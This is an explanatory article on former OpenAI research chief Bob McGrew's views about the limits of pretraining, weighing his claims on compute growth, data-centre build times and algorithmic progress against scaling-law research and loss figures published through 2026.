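# Bob McGrew on the Limits of Pretraining and the Role of Compute

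## Who is Bob McGrew, and what has he said about scaling?

Bob McGrew was chief research officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, until November 2024. In a handful of interviews since then, he has given an insider's account of AI progress, focusing on scaling, which means improving a model by using more data and computation. He says the oldest form of scaling still works but has become slow and expensive, because each gain takes many times more computation than the last and the data centres needed take years to build. He thinks a newer method, in which a model learns to work through a problem before answering, can improve faster for now.

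McGrew came to AI fairly late. He was an early engineer at PayPal and then led engineering and product management at the data-analysis company Palantir for its first decade, according to the episode notes of Unsupervised Learning's *Former Chief Research Officer of OpenAI Bob McGrew* (2024). He left in 2015 to found a robotics company and learned to train neural networks by teaching a robot to play checkers from camera images, but decided that the business was years too early. He joined OpenAI in 2017. A podcast biography in Anghami's *How To Build The AGI Future* credits him with leading the development of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1, the company's first reasoning model. After leaving OpenAI, he advised Thinking Machines Lab, the company of its former chief technology officer Mira Murati, and co-founded Arda, which makes AI software for factories. Arda became publicly known in March 2026, when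 PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Research Chief Aims to Bring AI to Manufacturing* relayed a report that it was raising $70 million. By October it had raised $232 million and reached a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI’s former research chief launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation* (2026).

McGrew watched OpenAI closely while scaling became its strategy. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a podcast transcript from June 2025, he recalls looking at the newly trained GPT-3 with a few colleagues in 2020 and finding the path to GPT-4 fairly obvious. A person in his post would have known how much computing each model took, how long OpenAI waited for its machines, and what its unreleased models could do. He saw other laboratories only from a distance, and his knowledge of OpenAI stopped being current in November 2024. Seven months later, he told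 Sequoia Capital that anyone outside a frontier laboratory was probably no longer seeing the newest ideas in reasoning. His account of 2020 to 2024 is therefore first-hand, but his statements about 2025 and later are a well-informed outsider's forecasts.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. Setting those numbers takes compute, or calculation, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations. Specialised chips in data centres perform these operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days.

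In pretraining, the first stage, the network works through an enormous collection of text and guesses each next word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). Software compares the guesses with the real text and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make the right words more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next word. In an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, which VoiceTube carries with subtitles, McGrew called this the core idea of GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of the kind: guessing the next word gave enough signal to produce a system that writes coherent text. He said that no one expected it to work, though it sounds obvious in retrospect, and that the researcher Alec Radford had to persist for years. To guess well across every sort of writing, a network has to pick up grammar, a great many facts and some ability to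 solve problems. It also improves in a regular way as compute, data and model size grow, and researchers call a measured regularity of this kind a scaling law.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training, a later stage, shapes how it behaves. *On GPT-4.5* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-4.5, which names two standard post-training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's preferences between answers determine which behaviour is rewarded.

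In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training rewards the good results. OpenAI was using it well before chatbots. Its system for the video game Dota 2 learned from huge amounts of play, and McGrew says this strengthened the lab's belief in scale as the way to improve AI. His own team later applied the same idea to a robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's Cube.

Reasoning is the newest ingredient, and McGrew explains it with multiplication. Most people can multiply two five-digit numbers with a scratch pad, but not if they must answer on the spot. Early models, including GPT-3, had no scratch pad. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Examples of people's thinking are scarce because people mostly publish only the finished result, so the model, as McGrew told Sequoia Capital, had to figure out how to reason for itself. It does this through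 reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens the lines of thought that led to good answers.

By "post-training" McGrew mainly means the work of giving a model its personality, and he counts reasoning separately. Many others use the term for everything after pretraining. For example, the research group Epoch AI writes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* that OpenAI chose to scale post-training, where McGrew would say that it chose to scale reasoning.

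A model that thinks before it answers also gives developers a second way to use compute, beyond training. The compute a model uses while answering is called test-time compute. In a December 2024 talk, available as a translated transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Former OpenAI Chief Scientist* (2024), McGrew estimated that a model that takes several hours over an answer instead of a few seconds uses roughly 10,000 times the compute, provided it can put the time to use. (Eight hours against three seconds is a ratio of 9,600.) This appealed to him because it requires no new data centre. That is true of a single long answer, but a company that wants to sell long answers to millions of customers will need plenty of machines.

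### The "wall" of late 2024

In the autumn of 2024, headlines declared scaling dead. According to Transformer, AI companies were reportedly no longer seeing enough return to keep enlarging their pretraining runs at the old pace. The circumstantial evidence was that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023 and, 21 months later, still had not released GPT-5.

People meant different things by the wall. Some meant that the scaling law was failing, so a larger run would bring little improvement. Others meant a data wall. The supply of useful text for pretraining is finite, so at some point a company runs short of fresh material for a larger model, however many chips it owns.

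McGrew said the long silence after GPT-4 came about because the machines were not ready. He told the hosts of Unsupervised Learning, a podcast from the venture capital firm Redpoint, that outside observers and laboratory staff differed more on this question than on almost any other. Most outsiders began paying attention when ChatGPT appeared, and GPT-4 followed about six months later by his recollection (it was under four). Everything seemed to be accelerating, so when the silence came, it was natural to infer that something had gone wrong.

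Staff inside the laboratory had seen GPT-3 in 2020 and measured progress from there. They knew that a full generation takes about a hundred times more effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms), and that most of this increase has to wait for new data centres. Nearly three years passed between GPT-3's publication and GPT-4's release, with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in between. By that standard, 21 months was not late. Outsiders had mistaken the brief gap between ChatGPT and GPT-4, an accident of release dates, for the normal pace.

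McGrew also thought OpenAI had made progress during the 21 months. It released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and he said that by various measures the model represented a hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-4. He regarded o1 as the next generation, and thought some people had not noticed because OpenAI had decided not to call it GPT-5.

This explains the silence well, but so would a wall, because from outside, a laboratory waiting for its data centre would have looked much the same as one that had run out of useful data. McGrew could presumably tell them apart, having seen OpenAI's internal results until the month before, but he offered no figures, and on the next pretrained model he said only that people would have to wait and see. People with inside access also reached different conclusions. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever,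 who was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and who McGrew says was in the room with GPT-3, later said that the age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that a new age of research would follow.

### The statements, in order

McGrew's known record on scaling consists of three long interviews and one short post, all within six months.

The Unsupervised Learning interview of 18 December 2024 covers the dispute most fully and is the source of the argument about waiting for data centres. It is also the hardest to quote, because the conversation was in English and the Wallstreetcn text is a machine translation back into English, which preserves the line of argument but not the exact wording. The headline and summary are less reliable than the transcript. The headline wrongly calls McGrew chief scientist, and the summary says he expects GPT-5 to be only ten times stronger than GPT-4. He said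 that before a full generation arrives, people would see a model with a tenfold increase, much as GPT-3.5 came before GPT-4. He was talking about compute. The summary replaced the intermediate model with GPT-5 and compute with strength, which turned a remark about the order of releases into a pessimistic forecast.

In Y Combinator's *How To Build The AGI Future* (31 January 2025), McGrew also said, "It is definitely the case that there is a data wall" for anyone who keeps using the old techniques. He found it "a little hard to say" whether the field had already reached it. He compared the situation to Moore's law, the long-running doubling in the power of computer chips, which looks like one exponential curve from a distance but is the sum of many S-shaped ones. Each technique improves quickly and then flattens out, and engineers attack the next bottleneck by another route. He saw pretraining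 as approaching its bottleneck and reasoning with test-time compute as the new route. VoiceTube's automatic subtitles garble names (o1 becomes "01", and the image generator DALL·E becomes "Dolly"), but they follow his sentences closely enough to quote with some care.

A month later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, to a mixed reception, and McGrew responded in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. He wrote that pretraining was not the best use of compute in 2025, since o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems. But he said pretraining was not dead and that "it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". Log-linear returns mean that multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of capability. He expected reasoning's early, easy gains to run out, after which the two methods would compete on more equal terms. People like to quote "pre-training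 isn't dead" on its own, which makes the post sound much more optimistic about pretraining than it is.

McGrew states his whole position most clearly in his Sequoia interview, released on the firm's podcast Training Data on 17 June 2025. He says there that pretraining's new role is to supply better architectures for reasoning models to build on. "There's not a wall here," he said of AI capabilities in general. When one of the hosts asked about pretraining, he answered that it was working really well and hitting diminishing returns. The interview is also the best source because it has a full transcript in the original English, although the summary above the transcript wrongly calls him OpenAI's former chief technology officer, which was Murati's title.

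McGrew's January and June statements are mostly compatible, although he described a definite wall in January and none in June. The wall was the limit of one technique, while in June he was describing the progress of the field as a whole. In January, too, he had expected that progress to continue. But his statements do differ on what holds pretraining back, naming compute in December and June and data in January. If compute is the constraint, progress should resume when the new data centres open. If data is, a laboratory could open the largest data centre in the world and still have too little to train on. McGrew does not say in any of these statements which limit he expects pretraining to reach first.

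McGrew appears to have said nothing in public about scaling in 2026. His reported remarks from that year are about Arda and American manufacturing. As of December 2026, his last known views on pretraining are therefore nearly eighteen months old, and the inside knowledge behind them is older.

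## Why does he say each step needs far more compute and years of building?

McGrew argues in his Sequoia Capital interview that pretraining advances slowly because its returns are log-linear, meaning that equal gains in intelligence need exponentially growing amounts of compute. He says a pretraining run already takes up the whole data centre for months. Better algorithms help a little, but a much larger run needs a new data centre, which takes years to build.

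Laboratories can't practically get far more compute by training for longer on the same machines. If a run takes three months, ten times the compute would take two and a half years, and a hundred times would take twenty-five. Laboratories have lengthened their runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*. It also concludes that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, and that frontier laboratories will reach that length around 2027.

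### Log-linear returns

McGrew's first premise can be written as a formula:

I = a + b·log10(C)

Here I is intelligence, C is training compute, a is the starting level and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds b. Going from 10 to 100 also adds b, but takes 90 extra units instead of 9. This is why McGrew calls diminishing returns "baked in". Under this formula, returns have been diminishing since the first model, and each equal gain takes more compute than the last even if nothing goes wrong.

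The formula is loosely based on a measured law. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss fell in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the compute used in training. Since 100^−0.05 is about 0.79, using a hundred times the compute cuts the loss by about a fifth. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening, though they noted that it eventually must.

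Later estimates of the exponent have barely changed. A survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that nearly all studies get about 0.05 when they fit the same simple curve. The paper also describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. With predictions that accurate, people at OpenAI could reasonably plan around the curve years before they had the machines.

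Intelligence, unlike prediction error, has no agreed unit, so whether returns look log-linear depends on the scale one picks. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a right answer (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong). At that rate, successive tenfold increases take a model from 50% to 69%, then 83%, then 91%, so equal steps in log-odds add fewer and fewer exam marks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) likewise fitted flattening S-curves to scores on six benchmarks.

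Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing McGrew's version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. On that scale, capability rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Their average slope implies that a hundredfold increase in compute, with methods unchanged, would raise capability by about three quarters of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But they estimated the slope from only three families of Llama models, and it varied by a factor of about 1.7 between them. McGrew's formula therefore seems to have about the right shape, but nobody knows b precisely.

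### One generation, worked through

A new generation of models takes a hundredfold increase in effective compute. McGrew says in the Wallstreetcn transcript that algorithms might contribute a factor of 1.5, 2 or 3, and that even this would be impressive. If they contribute a factor of 3, hardware and training time must provide the remaining factor of about 33. A laboratory could reach that with chips twice as fast, a run 1.5 times as long and 11 times as many chips (2 × 1.5 × 11 = 33).

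Chips get faster with time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. Training runs can be lengthened perhaps once more before they reach the nine-month limit. The rest of the increase has to come from more chips. Eleven times GPT-4's reported 25,000 chips is 275,000, and a company that wants hundreds of thousands of chips usually has to build data centers to hold them.

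Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building an ordinary new data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. It estimates that each further tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. One exception is xAI, which built its Colossus site, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI gives a build time of 2.1 years for the largest sites, which draw a gigawatt of power. This is measured from the start of construction, as Epoch AI's *Data centers buildout speeds* explains, so it excludes any earlier planning and financing.

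The time between generations depends on how fast compute grows, not just on build time, because companies start the next site before they finish the last one. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate. At that rate, a 33-fold increase takes 2.2 years, and the full hundredfold increase, without algorithmic improvements, takes 2.9 years.

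A single company's compute may grow more slowly than that. OpenAI's total compute grew about 3 times a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and at that rate the 33-fold increase takes 3.2 years. Compute for training runs can grow faster than the total for a while if a lab gives them a larger share of its machines, which Epoch AI thought could continue for another year or two. So McGrew exaggerates a little when he says a run takes all of the data centre. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months. Eleven times as many chips at twice the speed is 22 times the capacity, which would take about two and a half years at that rate, so McGrew's "years" comes to two or three.

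### The price of another nine

In December 2024, McGrew gave a parallel rule for reliability while discussing agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. He said that raising reliability from 90% to 99% takes about ten times more compute, that going from 99% to 99.9% takes another ten times more, and that each tenfold step is a year or two of work. These gains matter because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a hundred-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

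His timing fits the hardware figures, since compute grows tenfold in 1.4 years if it increases 5 times a year, and in 2.1 years if it increases 3 times a year. The claim that each step needs ten times the compute has much weaker support. Superagent (2025), a software company's blog, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on his experience with self-driving cars at Tesla: "Every single nine is the same amount of work." This supports a constant requirement for each nine, but it concerns a different technology and doesn't say how much compute is needed.

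The MMLU-Pro results suggest that pretraining, at least, needs far more than ten times the compute. Going from 90% to 99% adds 2.4 to the log-odds, which takes about a thousand times the compute at 0.79 per tenfold increase. The comparison is rough, because exam questions are a poor stand-in for agent tasks and the calculation assumes that methods stay the same. Still, the choice of test is unlikely to explain a gap between ten and a thousand. McGrew's rule is more believable if the "year or two of work" also produces better methods, including better reasoning.

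Reliability can also take much less compute than he says. When a program's errors are independent and it is right more than half the time, running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer adds each extra nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) with a roughly fixed number of extra runs. This helps less with a language model, because a model that misreads a request once tends to misread it again.

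### Do better algorithms shorten the wait?

The weakest premise is that algorithms contribute only a factor of three per generation. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out nearly three years apart, so that works out to a factor of about 1.5 a year, and almost every published estimate is higher.

The lowest estimate comes from Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 experiment that paired every year's public model recipe from 2019 to 2025 with every year's public training data. Newer recipes and data together multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, and better data contributed more than better model design. However, these runs used only about a two-millionth of GPT-4's compute. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets a similar 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed.

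Among the higher estimates, *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the rate at about 3 times a year, based on the falling price of running models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Ho and colleagues estimate 6, with a range from 1 to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess for 2026 is 10, this time including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest estimate.

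Much of this spread comes from measuring different things. The MIRI figure measures how much less compute a developer needs to match a level that somebody has already reached. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), but a laboratory at the frontier has no stronger model to copy from. Mertens and colleagues found both patterns in the same data. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest exam score fell 50-fold. At the frontier, which is what McGrew was talking about, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between the best early model and the best late one, while shared algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 7.5.

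Some algorithmic gains also appear only once the hardware is available. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times at a harder one, and they extrapolate to about 350 times at 2023 levels of compute. They estimate overall algorithmic progress at 2.1 times a year and attribute most of it to two changes that bring larger gains as training runs grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the extreme case, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them.

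If this is right, much of what looks like a substitute for a new data centre actually comes from having one. But the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, which Ho calls heroic. He also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

The table shows how much the time needed for a hundredfold gain in effective compute depends on the estimated rate, assuming that each rate holds steady and applies in full at the frontier.

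| Algorithmic gain per year | Years with no new hardware | Years with compute growing 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× (Dwarkesh Podcast) | 10.2 | 2.2 |
| 2.1× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| 3× (*The Price of Progress*) | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 10× (Epoch AI) | 2.0 | 1.2 |

If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year or less, McGrew is right that a laboratory has to wait for construction, because algorithms alone would take at least twice as long to deliver a generation's gain. He is wrong if it grows tenfold a year, since a laboratory could then gain a generation on its existing machines in about the time it takes to build new ones. Ho's figure covers reasoning as well as pretraining, and a rate near threefold seems more likely for pretraining at the frontier. That rate would still produce several times the algorithmic gain McGrew allows over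 a generation.

Even so, counting better algorithms does not bring the next generation much closer, because past generations benefited from them too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that physical compute grew roughly 10,000-fold over the two generations from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that better algorithms added a further factor of 80. McGrew's hundredfold per generation therefore matches the growth in physical compute alone. With algorithms included, each generation was a gain of about 900-fold, which would take 2.5 years to repeat if compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold. If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year all along, past generations were larger still, and the next would take 2.4 years.

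## Has pretraining slowed in the way he described?

Pretraining has slowed only partly in the way McGrew described. OpenAI's pretrained models improved very little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the end of 2025, which fits his account of long waits between generations. In 2026 they improved much faster than that account allows, and most of the gain can't have come from new data centres.

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out in this dispute that "slowed" can mean three things. The scaling law might be failing, so that larger training runs no longer produce models that predict text as well as the law implies. Laboratories might have stopped making their runs much larger. Or the law might hold and the runs might keep growing, but each tenfold increase benefits users less than the last.

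McGrew told Sequoia Capital that there is "a very clear scaling law" for both pretraining and reasoning. He also thinks pretraining compute is still growing, but in jumps, as new data centres open. He has said less about how useful the gains are in practice. His log-linear formula gives every tenfold increase in compute the same gain, so it doesn't allow for the possibility that the tenfold increase after GPT-4 was less useful than the one before. He called reasoning the better use of compute in 2025, but that could be true even if pretraining had not become less useful.

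### GPT-4.5

In December 2024 McGrew told listeners to expect an intermediate model with about ten times the compute before the next full generation. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 two months later. He had only recently left the company and very likely knew about the run, so he deserves little credit for the forecast, but his compute estimate was about right. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's training team as saying that it treats each whole GPT number as a hundredfold increase, which makes half a number a tenfold increase.

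OpenAI made modest claims for GPT-4.5. Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned that it was not a reasoning model and would not crush benchmarks, though he found a kind of magic in it. The company described it as "not a frontier model" even though it was the largest it had trained, and soon withdrew the model. Ord took the quiet reception as a sign that scaling was yielding less. He recalls that people were astonished when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 and that researchers needed new benchmarks, and he saw nothing like that for GPT-4.5. Others reply that GPT-4.5 scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. Neither argument is decisive, because astonishment is hard to measure and two years of better post-training must account for some of the SWE-Bench gain.

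The bigger problem was that people compared GPT-4.5 with o1 and its successor o3, which had learned to reason. GPT-4.5 had more pretraining and no reasoning, so they were comparing two different methods. Measuring the effect of the extra pretraining requires comparing GPT-4.5 with an earlier model that doesn't reason either.

Figures from late 2026 make this possible. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Log-perplexity is the average loss over every token in the test text, and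 lower is better. OpenAI's test text is its own private code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a 37% chance and GPT-4 gave it 40%.

Two weeks later Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. The reply also compared OpenAI's losses with an index of general capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the numbers:

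| Model | Trained to reason? | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points, so the larger pretraining run improved performance. But o1 gained 15.5 points without predicting text any better than GPT-4o. These results support both claims in McGrew's post of early 2025, that pretraining still worked and that reasoning was a better use of compute.

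The gain was also roughly the size one would expect. GPT-4.5 covered a bit under half the distance from GPT-4o to o3. The slope Ho and colleagues measured implies that a tenfold increase in compute should cover about three-eighths of the somewhat longer distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The comparison is loose, but it doesn't support the idea that the results of the tenfold increase after GPT-4 were disappointing.

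With the usual scaling exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute should cut loss by 11%, but loss fell by only 4% from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. This isn't enough to show that the scaling law failed, because some of any codebase is unpredictable, such as an arbitrary variable name. Loss therefore has a floor, and percentage gains shrink as models approach it. Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they are. OpenAI's training team, which could compare the result with its own forecasts, said that loss still falls predictably with scale.

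### Did the runs stop growing?

GPT-4.5 arrived 23 months after GPT-4 with ten times the compute. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year, close to the growth in OpenAI's total compute. This fits McGrew's "years" well, but what happened next doesn't. By OpenAI's convention, GPT-5 should have taken about 10^27 operations, but Transformer reports Epoch AI's estimate that it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Drawing on Epoch AI's figures, Ord estimates that almost three years after GPT-4, the total training compute of OpenAI's leading model was only about twice GPT-4's. Yet Epoch AI found dramatic benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

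In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord concludes that the growth of pretraining compute "stalled out". He estimates that the compute used to pretrain a frontier model once grew more than tenfold a year and now grows less than threefold. He thinks the practical value of each tenfold increase has fallen too, though he suspects the scaling law itself still holds unchanged. Part of his explanation is that a larger model costs more to run for every answer it gives customers. He also points to xAI, which trained a model with even more compute than GPT-4.5 and ended up with roughly the fifth-best model in the field.

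Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, is the best-known critic of this view. He argues that GPT-4.5 disappointed people because they expected the effect of a hundredfold increase in compute and got that of a tenfold one. In his view, the machines for a hundredfold increase will arrive between 2028 and 2030. Estimates on this side of the argument put the first models to make proper use of a larger pretraining run, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, at 8 to 15 times GPT-4's compute, and the models of 2028 to 2030, trained at two-gigawatt sites, at about 900 times.

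The two sides mostly disagree about whether to call the current growth in pretraining compute a stall, and less about how fast it is. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 in 2022, so reaching 900 times its compute in 2028 would take growth of 3.1 times a year, and reaching it in 2030 would take 2.3 times a year. Ord says growth is now under three times a year. At 2.3 to 3.1 times a year, a hundredfold increase takes between four and five and a half years, which is slower than McGrew suggested.

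Neither side had Anthropic's numbers, which came out in December 2026. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Leaked figures for GPT-4 imply that its training run took about 2 × 10^25 operations, if the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. By that estimate, most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than five times the compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained four years earlier.

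This is awkward for McGrew's account, because Anthropic had plenty of new machines. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about a ninetyfold increase on an annual basis. Much of the money must have gone on serving customers and running experiments. Still, if Anthropic's pretraining had only been waiting for a data centre, the company would have used more of the new capacity on larger runs. Nesov cautions that McCandlish said "most" and that the largest Claude models, the Mythos and Fable line, may well have gone over the limit, in which case McGrew's account could still hold for them. For the rest, McCandlish credits many of the recent gains to better algorithms, which McGrew had expected to help only "a little bit".

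### The jump in 2026

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely fell for almost three years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, and that most of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's first groundbreaking results in mathematics to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

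New construction could not plausibly produce that drop in under a year. Going from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about 30 times the compute if the usual exponent of 0.05 applies, and more than 10,000 times if each tenfold increase brings only the gain that GPT-4.5 got from its own. OpenAI's total compute was growing about threefold a year, so most of the gain must have come from better methods, better data, or machines that OpenAI already had but hadn't yet used for pretraining.

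gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that combines these. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With the problems solved, OpenAI could apply the backlog of improvements and then run several larger trainings in quick succession on machines that were already there. The gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 was five or six months, and outsiders put a very large run at three to four months, so the dates work.

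If gw is right, McGrew was right about the length of the wait and partly wrong about its cause. He said OpenAI was waiting for machines, but by gw's account it had more than it knew how to use. And once the wait ended, OpenAI made its next big improvement in about six months, a timescale McGrew had told Sequoia Capital was possible for reasoning but not for pretraining.

Ord suspects that the sharp bend in OpenAI's chart is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The test set is also all code, and a company can make a model better at predicting code just by adding more code to the training mix. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would also help test McGrew's claim, because without it nobody outside OpenAI can distinguish the effect of larger training runs from that of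 better ones. The chart also can't confirm whether GPT-6 used more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI had expected.

But Anthropic has also seen a late drop in loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased model from November 2026 has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Each company measures loss on its own code, so one can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Since both companies saw a late drop, OpenAI's is less likely to be a quirk of its test set.

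It's less clear how much the drop matters in practice. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that OpenAI's perplexity breaks from its earlier trend while two broad indexes of capability do not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing extra output tokens. If so, a better base model might not show its full advantage until reasoning training catches up.

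### New architectures while waiting

McGrew thought that pretraining work should continue between one new data centre and the next. He told Sequoia Capital that its real use in 2025 was to try out better architectures, the designs that determine how a network's parts connect. He wanted models that cost less to run and could handle a longer context, meaning more text at once.

Both matter more once models reason. In a standard transformer, each new token draws on every earlier one, so a chain of thought 50 times as long needs about 2,500 times as many comparisons between tokens. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to length, so the total rises by less. A design that reduces the computation spent on comparisons makes long reasoning cheaper for customers and speeds up reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times.

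However, a laboratory usually can't move an old model into a new architecture. Pretraining tunes billions of numbers to work together in one architecture, and they are of little use in another. McGrew says the laboratory has to start "back from the beginning", pretrain the new architecture and then repeat all the reasoning training. It therefore makes sense to save up improvements and adopt them together, and Brockman's description of Spud sounds a lot like that approach.

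Six months before the Sequoia interview, McGrew was much less enthusiastic about new architectures, calling them overhyped in the Wallstreetcn transcript because they tend to fail at scale. He may have changed his mind, but more likely he was talking about different kinds of architecture. In June he still expected people in 2035 to name the transformer as one of the fundamental ideas behind AI, so he probably wanted refinements of it, and the architectures he had called overhyped were probably its proposed replacements. In between, he told Y Combinator that better architectures and optimisation improve the slope of the scaling law, according to Summify's *Bob McGrew*, a machine-written summary. A steeper slope means a larger gain from every later tenfold increase in compute, so the best time to find one is before the new data centre opens. His worry about scale still applies, since a design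 that looks good in a small test can waste months of an expensive run.

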